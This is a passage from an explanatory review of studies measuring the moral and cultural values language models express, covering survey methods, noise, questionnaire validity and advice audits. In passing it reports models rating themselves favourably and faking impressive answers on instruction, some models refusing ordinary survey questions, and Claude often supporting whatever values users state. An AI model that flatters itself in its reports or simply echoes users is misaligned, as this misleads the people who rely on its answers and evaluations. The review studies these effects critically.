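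The effect of a language also varies between studies. GPT-3.5-Turbo's loyalty score was highest in Russian, but *One Model, Many Morals*, which used the older questionnaire and combined several models' answers, found markedly low loyalty in Russian. If Russian text gave models a particular set of values, the two results should have been more alike.

### Survey questions in each country's languages

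Vicario and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with those of national populations on 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each question is about whether an act such as divorce or tax cheating can be justified, with answers on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They put each question to the model ten times in each of the languages the surveys had used for it, keeping the official wording.

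The prompts didn't name a country, so the researchers calculated each country's score by weighting the model's answers in each language by that language's share of the country's questionnaires. For Switzerland, the weights were about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but languages that produced similar answers didn't clearly belong to the same families. Its answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries.

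The researchers then tested whether the model preserved the moral differences between countries. For each pair of countries, they calculated a version of the Euclidean distance that averages the squared gaps across questions, once with people's answers and once with the model's. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were generally closer together in the model's answers than in people's. Within each group, distances tended to increase slightly, except between countries that share a language. The homogenisation was therefore selective, and it depended on the subject of the question.

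| Acts | GPT-4o-mini's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, taking bribes | Stricter for most countries, with little variation between countries |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the range of WEIRD countries, whatever the language |
| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More accepting for non-WEIRD countries, with no consistent direction for WEIRD ones |
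| Political violence | Generally more accepting, with more variation between countries |

Most of the convergence came from the questions about sexuality, family and medical ethics, on which people in WEIRD countries tend to be more accepting. One passage in the paper describes the model as more restrictive than people in non-WEIRD countries on these questions. That seems to be a mistake, because both the formula for the differences and the paper's discussion imply that the model was more permissive.

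Homogenisation alone doesn't explain the model's answers on political violence, which varied widely even though people in most countries reject it. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on which kind of violence the model associates with the question. Because only one question covers the subject, a small difference in translation could have a large effect.

The method also creates some of the convergence. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia were all assigned the model's Arabic answers, so the results could not show any differences between them. English answers made up 86% of Kenya's score, which made it resemble Britain's regardless of what the model had learned about Kenya. Shared languages can't explain the convergence between countries such as Sweden and Indonesia, but they make the overall pattern harder to interpret.

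Vicario and colleagues' finding of a poorer match outside the West agrees with the 48-country study by Zewail and colleagues, in which switching to local languages didn't remove the models' errors. However, Vicario and colleagues tested only one model, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations.

### Multilingual ability and cultural fit

A model has multilingual ability if it understands and writes several languages well. It has cultural fit if its answers resemble the answers speakers of those languages give. A model can have multilingual ability without cultural fit, just as an American newspaper translated perfectly into Danish would still reflect an American perspective.

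Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models' language ability and cultural fit improve together. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They told each model to imagine surveying people on a topic and to write those people's replies, rather than give its own opinion. The prompt didn't say where the people lived. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers scored cultural fit by correlating the share of replies in favour on each topic with the share in real surveys.

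They also scored each model's ability in each language on standard tests, then used regression to estimate how cultural fit changed as ability rose. For Gemma, fit improved with ability in all four languages. The table gives the OpenAI results, where a positive coefficient means more able models fitted better. The last column counts the models from both families whose answers were closer to Americans' than to those of people in the countries where the language is native.

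| Language | OpenAI coefficient | p-value | Models closer to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 | 6 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 | 0 of 6 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI's models therefore matched Dutch speakers' values less closely as their language ability improved. With only three models per family, the individual coefficients are uncertain, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models reliably reflect local values better as they become more fluent. The amount of available text doesn't explain the results well either. Dutch has several times as many speakers as Danish, yet more models leaned towards American values in Dutch.

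The researchers measured self-consistency by repeating a topic with different prompts and comparing the model's answers. Self-consistency predicted cultural fit better than language ability did, with a coefficient of 0.62, though even the best fit was only about 0.4. The models were less consistent than repeated samples of human answers, which correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84. Answers that change from prompt to prompt can't correlate strongly with any population's, so a newer model may score better on cultural fit just because its answers are steadier.

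Jian and colleagues found a more favourable effect when the prompt also named the country. They tested eight open models on 27 countries and compared English prompts with prompts in Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. The local language usually made the models more accurate, but the Llama 3 models did worse for Arabic-speaking countries and Qwen2.5-3B did worse for Spanish-speaking ones. In four of the models, the gains were concentrated in certain language groups and made accuracy less even across countries. A local language can therefore help a model use what it has learned about a named country, but this is different from expressing that country's values by default.

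*MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups, and found that strong multilingual performance could hide poor knowledge of local culture. Knowing a country's festivals or famous books is different from sharing its values, but a user could easily mistake fluent writing for evidence of either.

### Translation and shared languages

A model can match one country better than another even when the two share a language. Jian and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Arabic text, and its accuracy rose by 3.4% for Morocco but fell by 1.2% for Jordan. Because Arabic speakers disagree with one another, a poor match with one Arabic-speaking country doesn't show that the model failed to learn from them.

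The effects of translation and language are harder to separate, because changing the language always changes the words. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) studied part of this problem with 11 more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. For each of 14 political topics, in each of 16 languages, every model wrote passages for a position, passages against it and neutral passages. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the same model's passages for and against the position.

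In the neutral passages, 88% of the variation came from differences between the ten prompts that each model received for a topic and language. The other 12% was systematic. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of this systematic variation, or about 7% of all the variation. Differences between models accounted for 12% of the systematic variation.

To estimate how much a different translation might matter, the researchers swapped near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within the same language. This moved the neutral passages by 0.163 points on the study's standardised scale, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. Swapping near-synonyms had more than half the effect of changing the language. Because the study used only one translation per language, it is unclear how much of the language effect would remain with a second one.

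The models tended to shift in the same way from one language to another, but this may be because they all received the same translations, not because they had learned the same cultural differences. The researchers found no match between the shifts and cultural values beyond what chance would produce. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) also reports no evidence of a cultural cause. If training text carried people's experience of corruption or weak courts, moral ratings should differ more between languages in stories about institutions than in other stories, but they did not across the nine language communities studied.

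These studies show that a model's answers in English poorly predict its answers in other languages. They give much weaker evidence that asking in a language leads the model to express the values of that language's speakers. The strongest evidence for this would be a change that appears with two independent translations and brings the answers closer to those of a particular population. The Jordanian example meets the second condition, but only on one question and with the country named in the prompt.

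## How far questionnaire results can be trusted

In psychology, a questionnaire is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. If a model answers 3 to every item on every run, its answers are perfectly reliable, but they may reflect only a bias toward the middle of the scale. Validity requires reliability, because answers that change with every small change in the prompt can't be a valid measure of stable values.

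### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey studies of models:

- Stability: a model's cultural leaning stays the same when the format of a question changes but its meaning doesn't.
- Extrapolability: a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others.
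- Steerability: a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular culture.

They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all of which companies have since replaced.

To test the stability of models' answers, the researchers took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often shifted answers by more than that. A gap that looks cultural could therefore come from listing "very important" last instead of first. But the researchers didn't give people both formats, so the result doesn't show that models are more sensitive to format than people are.

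A second test of stability had models rate cover letters for job applications. GPT-4o rewrote the letters in opposing styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately, whether they gave reasons first, how many points the scale had, and whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 14 produced statistically significant differences, compared with about one expected by chance.

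The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret. For changes with two conditions, Khan and colleagues used this formula, where μ is a condition's average rating and w is its share of all the ratings:

Effect = |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

If both conditions average 0.5 but one has 60% of the ratings, the formula gives 0.10, even though the format made no difference. If each condition has half the ratings, the formula gives half the real difference between the averages. The significance tests kept the number of ratings in each condition fixed, so they are better evidence of instability than the effect sizes.

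To test extrapolability, the researchers had each model answer Hofstede's survey on behalf of 13 of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by their scores on every smaller set of dimensions, and checked whether the groupings agreed. With only one or two dimensions, agreement was close to chance in both the model and human data, so a single score is a poor guide to the culture of a model or a country.

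In the steerability test, the models answered the opinion questions as if they were people from 15 countries. The average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of people in different countries. Software that searched for a better prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94, so people's answers were still closer, on average, to those of people in other countries than to the models' answers.

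Part of that ratio probably comes from comparing a single respondent with an average. Suppose half of a country's people answer 0 and half answer 1. The country's average is 0.5, and every resident is 0.5 away from it. A model that picks one option at a temperature of 0 would be just as far from the average as every resident, so this measure would make them all look "un-humanlike".

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they gave GPT-4o a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison among 11 countries. The neutral answers don't prove that the model treats all lives equally, since developers may have trained it to avoid such choices. But a forced choice can make a very slight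 leaning look like a ranking. Prompts that ban refusals and disclaimers, as Aksoy's did, carry a similar risk.

### Noise and the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's apparent position is noise. In May and July 2026 they put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and smaller models from the United States, France and China. One model, AceGPT-7B, had extra training in Arabic. For each question, they calculated three standard deviations:

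- Sampling noise: how much a model's answers varied when the same prompt ran ten times.
- Prompt noise: how much they varied across 30 versions of the instructions, written in a neutral, friendly or combative tone.
- Signal: how much the models' average answers differed from one another.

They then combined the three into a ratio:

Noise-to-signal ratio = (sampling noise + prompt noise) / signal

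If sampling noise is 0.4, prompt noise is 0.8 and the signal is 1.0, the ratio of noise to signal is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers (42%), and above 2 for 14 of them.

The threshold is strict because independent sources of noise partly cancel out. Combined in the usual way, the two noise sources in the example give √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.89, which is below the signal. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at settings that produced no sampling noise, so its ratios are probably too low.

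The signal in this ratio is how much the models differ from each other, not how much countries differ. Suppose every model rates the justifiability of homosexuality between 8 and 9 out of 10, while people in some country average 3. The ratio could be high because the models hardly differ, yet all of them would clearly be more accepting than that country's people. A high ratio is therefore a strong reason not to rank the models, but only weak evidence that the models as a group don't differ from a human population.

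The table gives the positions of seven models under the neutral prompts. Higher numbers mean more self-expressive or more secular values.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular values | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
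| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expressive half of the map, and their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues had reported for OpenAI's models. The models' exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units, which is comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. On average, friendly and combative prompts both pushed models further towards secular and self-expressive values.

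Qwen2.5 3B is also an example of how answers can be reliable without being valid, that is, steady without resembling those of any real population. Its answers were among the steadiest of the 12 models', but its score for secular values was so high that it fell outside the plotted map.

The other two models had no position because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B never answered those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B never answered the one on national pride. In an earlier run, the researchers had changed "How important is God" to a question about "the role of God", partly to avoid a refusal from AceGPT-7B. The median ratio was 1.45 with that wording and fell to 0.95 when they restored the original. Rewording a question to get more answers can therefore make the answers less reliable.

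### Prompts, decoding and metrics

Libovický asked models World Value Survey questions in two ways, requesting either only a number or step-by-step reasoning first, and also compared greedy decoding with random sampling. The table shows the average squared difference between each model's answers and those of Americans, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, random | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, random |
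|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Between human populations, the same measure ranges from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. Under one method, Mistral 7B answered about as much like Americans as people in other Western countries do, but under the other, its answers differed from Americans' far more than Iranians' answers differ from Germans'. The order of the models also changed, with Qwen2.5 7B closest to Americans in the first column and furthest from them in the second.

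Results also depend on the choice of metric. Squared difference compares average answers, while Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common metric, compares how answers are spread across the options. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 or 6 will match the average but not the spread. Across setups, the two metrics correlated at 0.83 for Mistral 7B but only 0.28 for LLaMA 3 8B.

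Neither metric measures whether answers to different questions are correlated as people's are, but Libovický's self-correlation distance does. It was between 0.64 and 0.95 for pairs of human populations, and between 1.1 and 2.1 between models and people. Mistral 7B's closest match on average answers, 0.022, had a self-correlation distance of 1.62, so its averages were close to people's even though its answers to different questions were not correlated in the same way.

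Libovický recommends asking the model for its reasoning before its answer, randomly sampling at least 100 answers, and reporting several metrics. The best argument for this method is that it resembles how people ordinarily use chatbots. Choosing it because it gives the closest match would be circular, since a researcher could make any model look better aligned by trying several methods and keeping the best result.

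### Whether a human scale works for a model

Psychologists validate a scale by checking its scores against other facts about the people who complete it. For example, Atari and colleagues note that people who scored high on purity on the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire also tended to attend religious services more often and to be more easily disgusted. A language model doesn't attend services, so this evidence can't be transferred to it. The MFQ-2's good reliability figures can't be transferred either, because they describe how consistently people answer related items.

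Evidence that a moral questionnaire works for language models has to come from the models' own output. One test is whether answers to related questions rise and fall together as the theory predicts, and the results so far are poor. Libovický found correlations that did not match the theory, and Kirgis's component analysis described where models differed but did not confirm the theory's groupings. Another test is whether questionnaire scores predict what models do elsewhere, such as when they give advice. Nunes and colleagues found little evidence that scores predict even the results of another moral test.

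### Answers that make a good impression

People often give the answers they think others will approve of, and models' answers may show the same bias. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes work by Salecha and colleagues in which models rated their own personalities favourably, with high extraversion and low neuroticism. It also cites work in which models avoided endorsing less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but expressed them when asked indirectly.

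In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how much instructions to impress could change the scores of nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. They wrote 50 fictional characters with known scores on five personality traits. Each model answered as each character twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. This gave 45 comparisons, one for each trait in each model.

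When the models rated one statement at a time, as they do in the MFQ-2, their scores shifted significantly in the flattering direction in all 45 comparisons. The researchers then paired the same statements so that both were about equally flattering, and asked the models which was more accurate. Only four of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant shift. The paired format was somewhat worse at recovering the characters' true scores, but it also produced half as many answers, which may explain some of the loss.

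The experiment shows that models can easily fake ratings when told to, not that they do so whenever they answer a questionnaire. It also covered personality rather than morality, but the same design would suit moral questionnaires. A researcher could pair a care item with an authority item that people find equally admirable, so that a model couldn't simply agree with both.

Research on culture faces a further difficulty because, as Okada and colleagues acknowledge, what counts as a good impression differs between cultures. Praising chastity might impress one audience and seem judgmental to another. If a model rates care high and purity low because its training favoured answers that win approval, the scores still show whose approval that was. They would be evidence of cultural bias, but poor evidence that the model has stable moral priorities behind its answers.

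### Whether the scales work across human cultures

Comparisons with people also depend on the human scores. To compare average scores between countries, researchers need three kinds of measurement invariance:

- The items group into the same foundations in every country.
- Each item reflects its foundation equally strongly in every country.
- People with the same level of concern give an item the same rating, whichever country they live in.

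The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an Egyptian and an Argentine care equally about purity, but "the human body should be treated like a temple" sounds like a religious duty to one and health advice to the other. They could rate the statement differently despite sharing the same level of moral concern.

The shortened version of the first questionnaire did not reliably meet the first condition in a 27-country test, which Atari and colleagues cite among their reasons for replacing the questionnaire. In each of the first nine countries, the standard five-foundation model produced impossible estimates, including correlations above 1 between foundations. A revised model worked in six of the next nine countries but in only two of the last nine. The participants were students who all saw the items in the same order, which may have contributed to these problems, but other questionnaires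 given to the same students performed better.

Results from other samples are mixed. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* supports five foundations across 30 societies, but reports that the items reflected them with different strength in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, so even this favourable result doesn't meet the second condition. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation of the shortened version to 1,496 students and found that their answers didn't fit the five foundations. Comparisons between models and national samples on the first questionnaire therefore have a weak human baseline.

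The MFQ-2 is better, but its invariance holds for only five of its six foundations. Atari and colleagues counted how often an item's baseline rating differed in a particular population, after allowing for people's level of concern, and accepted a rate of up to 25%. The rate was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality and 24.6% for loyalty. It was 39.5% for purity, and Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing countries' averages.

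This is a problem because purity is the foundation on which populations differ most, and it features in many claims about models. Atari and colleagues attribute most of the problem to Argentina and Chile, but by their own figures those two countries account for only 10 of the 45 mismatches. Large differences in purity scores are probably still real. Egypt averaged 4.19 and Ireland 2.51, a gap that different readings of a few items are unlikely to explain. But the nearly equal scores of Argentina (2.60) and New Zealand (2.58) don't establish that people there care equally about purity.

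Each translation also needs its own testing. In March 2026, Musa, Müller and Hopp wrote in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* that no validated German version existed, and published a plan to test one on about 1,200 people.

### Online samples as national baselines

The first MFQ-2 country averages came from online panels of about 205 people per country, balanced by age, gender and politics. Individual scores typically have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so chance could produce a difference of up to about 0.16 between two countries' averages. The difference between the average loyalty scores of Belgium (3.62) and Switzerland (3.58) is well within that range.

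Larger samples would reduce this error, but they wouldn't make the participants more representative. The Belgian and Swiss participants answered in French, although many people in both countries speak another language. Kenyans and Nigerians answered in English. Atari and colleagues' table lists Spanish as the language for Morocco, which is either a misprint or a sign of a very unusual sample. Münker used the averages from these samples as the human baseline, so a model that didn't match the Moroccan average may have been compared with an unrepresentative group of Moroccans.

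The human responses used as baselines also become outdated. The panels date from May 2021, and Nguyen and Ahmad warn that attitudes may have changed since people answered the surveys behind their map. A model trained on recent text could differ from an old survey partly because attitudes in the country have changed.

### What researchers mean by culture

A test can be valid only as a measure of something specific, and research on language models is often vague about what it is measuring. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024. None explicitly defined culture, beyond general phrases such as a group's way of life, so the choice of data served as the definition. To represent a culture, 37 papers used a region, 35 used a language, and 17 used both. The papers covered topics ranging from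 moral values to food.

Researchers can reasonably use such stand-ins if they draw conclusions only about the stand-ins themselves. But Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that the usual categories follow Western debates about diversity and neglect others, such as caste, that matter more elsewhere.

Anthropologists distinguish between thin descriptions, which record what people do or believe as an outsider sees it, and thick descriptions, which include people's own account of why. Moral questionnaires give thin descriptions. Two people may both rate obedience to parents at 5, one out of religious duty and the other because parents support their children well into adulthood. A model that also answers 5 matches both people's ratings but does not necessarily represent either person's reasons.

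### Which conclusions survive

Defenders of survey studies can reply that noise doesn't explain a consistent direction. Random errors would scatter models across the map, but all ten of Nguyen and Ahmad's were in the same half. If each model had an even chance of landing in either half, that would happen about twice in a thousand tries. The real chance is higher because the models aren't fully independent. Some come from the same company, and many learned from similar text. Still, many other studies found similar results. Adilazuarda and colleagues criticise the methods of the papers they reviewed, but report that almost all found that models were biased towards Western culture or English, or performed better on them.

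Khan and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because the researchers tested how much answers changed with the format, not whether the average over many formats leaned towards the West. If a model's answers ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 depending on the format, they would be unstable, but all of them would still be above a country's average of 0.4. Khan and colleagues themselves say their work doesn't show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid".

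Agreement between studies can't rule out a flaw they share. Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, and they suggest that the Western result may reflect this kind of survey more than the models' training data. But human populations get widely varying results on the same survey, so it doesn't produce a Western result regardless of who answers. Vicario and colleagues and Zewail and colleagues used local languages and different questions, and also found a poorer match outside the West. A tendency to give approved answers could affect all of these studies, but it would explain the Western result only if it favoured answers that are more common in the West.

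The evidence therefore strongly supports the broad finding that most models' default answers lean towards those of rich Western countries. It also supports, less firmly, the finding that models estimate moral values less accurately for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa, although errors like those in Münker's tables make some of it unusable.

Questionnaire results rarely support finer claims. GPT-4o and Yi 6B were about half a unit apart on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, but a change of tone could move a model by more than two units, so there is no good basis for calling one more Western than the other. Naming the single country that a model most resembles is just as risky, because the answer can change with the prompt, the decoding method or the metric. A difference of a tenth of a point on one moral foundation may just be sampling error in the human data.

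Nguyen and Ahmad recommend publishing the noise-to-signal ratio for each question and leaving out questions where it exceeds 1. In their data, this would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. But the question on abortion had the highest median ratio, and leaving it out would remove from the map one of the issues on which societies disagree most. Averaging answers over many prompts would reduce the noise and keep such questions, but it would require more runs.

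## Cultural values in advice, conversation and writing help

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice about an unhappy marriage or help with an email than to ask it to rate a moral statement. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users expressed themselves grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. These figures describe what people use a chatbot for, but not whether its replies change their values.

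Because questionnaire scores may not predict the advice a model gives, researchers have also tested the advice directly.

### Advice for people in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child must choose between a job abroad and caring for ageing parents.

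The prompts represented users from ten countries, under four conditions:

| Condition | Language of the prompt | Country named? | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | United States |
| 2 | Local language | No | The other nine |
| 3 | Local language | Yes | The other nine |
| 4 | English | Yes | The other nine |

Conditions 3 and 4 both include a sentence such as "I am from India", so any difference between them should come from the language. The design produced 840 answers and no refusals. The paper counts seven languages, although its list of countries includes nine.

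Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the average of their ratings was the advice score. Jeripity Venkata then matched each dilemma to a question from the World Values Survey, converted each country's average answer to the same scale, and subtracted it:

Gap = advice score − survey score

A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the country's survey score. The gap averaged +0.76 overall, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and Japan had the only negative one, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models push Western individualism on most users but advise Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-oriented.

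The gap also varied by topic. It was +1.85 for the woman's career, +1.80 for an arranged marriage and +1.44 for an unhappy marriage. It was −0.04 when a religious event clashed with a professional opportunity, and −0.26 when an employee wanted to challenge a manager's decision.

### What the gap measures

The average gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it remained significant in analyses that accounted for the repeated use of the same dilemmas and countries. It is harder to say what the gap means. The next table averages the paper's figures for each country. The last column covers only condition 4, where the prompts differed only in the country's name.

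| Country | Survey score | Advice score, all conditions | Advice score, condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | 3.78 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | 3.05 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | 4.40 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.50 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | – |
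| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | 3.50 |

The survey scores span about two points, while all the advice scores except India's fall between 3.65 and 4.23. When advice scores are nearly constant, the gap must be largest where the survey score is lowest. If the advice for each of the nine countries outside the United States had scored 3.79, the average for those countries, Nigeria's gap would still have been +1.74 and Japan's −0.32. Most of the difference between the two countries' gaps therefore comes from the survey scores.

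Japan's result is also weak evidence of a stereotype, because the advice for Japanese users scored about the same as the advice for Chinese and Mexican users. Four of Japan's ten survey scores were already 5.00, the top of the scale, so no advice could have produced a positive gap on those dilemmas. The paper describes India's gap of +0.82 as one of the two largest, but its own figures show larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil.

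Part of Nigeria's gap comes from prompts that gave no sign the user was Nigerian. The study used English for Nigeria, so condition 2 was the same as the American prompt, and the advice scored almost the same (4.17, against 4.23 for the United States). Naming Nigeria in the prompt lowered the score to about 3.8. Counting only the prompts that named the country would reduce the gap to about +1.7.

The survey scores may also come from the wrong questions. The paper identifies questions by number, but most of its labels for them don't match the question list published by the World Values Survey (2023).

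| Number | Label in the audit | Subject in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

Only the religion label matches, and it covers two of the ten dilemmas. If the printed numbers are correct, the audit compared advice about arranged marriage with opinions on respect for authority, and advice about challenging a manager with trust in the government. The numbers could be misprints, but the paper doesn't give enough information to rule out the more serious error of actually making these mismatched comparisons.

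The conversion to a five-point scale raises another doubt. According to the paper, a score of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average was at the very end of the answer scale, which would require practically every respondent to choose the same extreme option. Japan scores 5.00 on Q45, but in the World Values Survey's Japanese data, 80.6% of respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing and most of the others said they wouldn't mind it. The paper's formula gives about 4.6 for those answers. The calculation may instead have stretched the countries' averages to fill the scale. If so, a survey score of 5 would mean that a country scored highest among those compared. An advice score of 5 means that the advice was strongly individualist, so subtracting one score from the other would make little sense.

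Even accurate survey scores would be a poor standard for advice. In one dilemma, a person has had severe anxiety for almost a year and a doctor has recommended therapy, but the family fears shame. The audit matches this to the importance of religion, on which Nigeria scores 1.09. To match that score, a model would have to give strongly collectivist advice, which here could mean telling a sick person to refuse treatment. Many devout Nigerians would presumably recommend the therapist. (Whether advice should follow local opinion at all is a separate question.)

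The wording of the dilemmas may also favour individualist answers. Most of the dilemmas come from someone who already wants, or has reason to want, the more independent choice. For example, the woman whose husband wants her to stay at home says, "I do not want to give up my career". An adviser who supports the person asking will therefore tend to look individualist.

The ratings are only moderately reliable. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, so they shared about a third of their variation. Averaging the scores helps, but not if both models share a bias about what counts as balanced advice. No people rated the answers. The judges also had access to each user's country, so associations with that country could have influenced their ratings.

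Comparisons among the advice scores are more useful because they don't depend on the survey. In condition 4, advice for Germans scored 4.40 and advice for Indians 3.05, so the models adjusted their advice to the country named. But no country's average fell below 3, the score for balanced advice. Adding the survey scores back to the gaps gives average advice scores by topic: about 4.3 for the woman's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage, 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, 3.2 for the religious event and 3.1 for challenging a manager. The models favoured individual choice in marriage much more than at work.

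Language had a smaller effect than naming the country. With the country named, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Because three models were tested, Claude's result is borderline and Gemini's could easily be due to chance.

### Values in real conversations

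In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, studied which values its models express in ordinary use. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and gave each value a short label, such as "professional growth". Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the labels they checked accurate.

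The most common values were about doing a job well. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Moral questionnaires hardly cover these, so even an accurate moral profile would describe only some of the values a model expresses in use. Huang and colleagues found at least one value in 98.6% of the conversations they kept, and autonomy is not among the ten most common. Jeripity Venkata instead cites the research as finding that Claude expressed values in about 35% of exchanges, with an emphasis on personal autonomy.

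Other values depended on the task. When people asked for relationship advice, Claude was especially likely to express "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". An emphasis on boundaries might seem individualist to someone who expects parents to have a say in a marriage. The main analysis doesn't compare countries or languages, so it can't show whether Claude gives such advice to everyone or mostly to people who would welcome it. The labels are also short English phrases, and people in different places may mean different things by a phrase like "filial piety", which was one of the rarer values. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrepresent perspectives from other cultures.

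Claude often went along with users' values. When users stated a value and Claude supported it, its reply expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. Claude strongly resisted users' values in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content. This suggests another explanation for the advice audit's results. A model that tends to support what users want will give individualist advice to people who say they want independence. If the same woman had written that she wanted to stay at home but felt guilty, the model might have supported that choice too.

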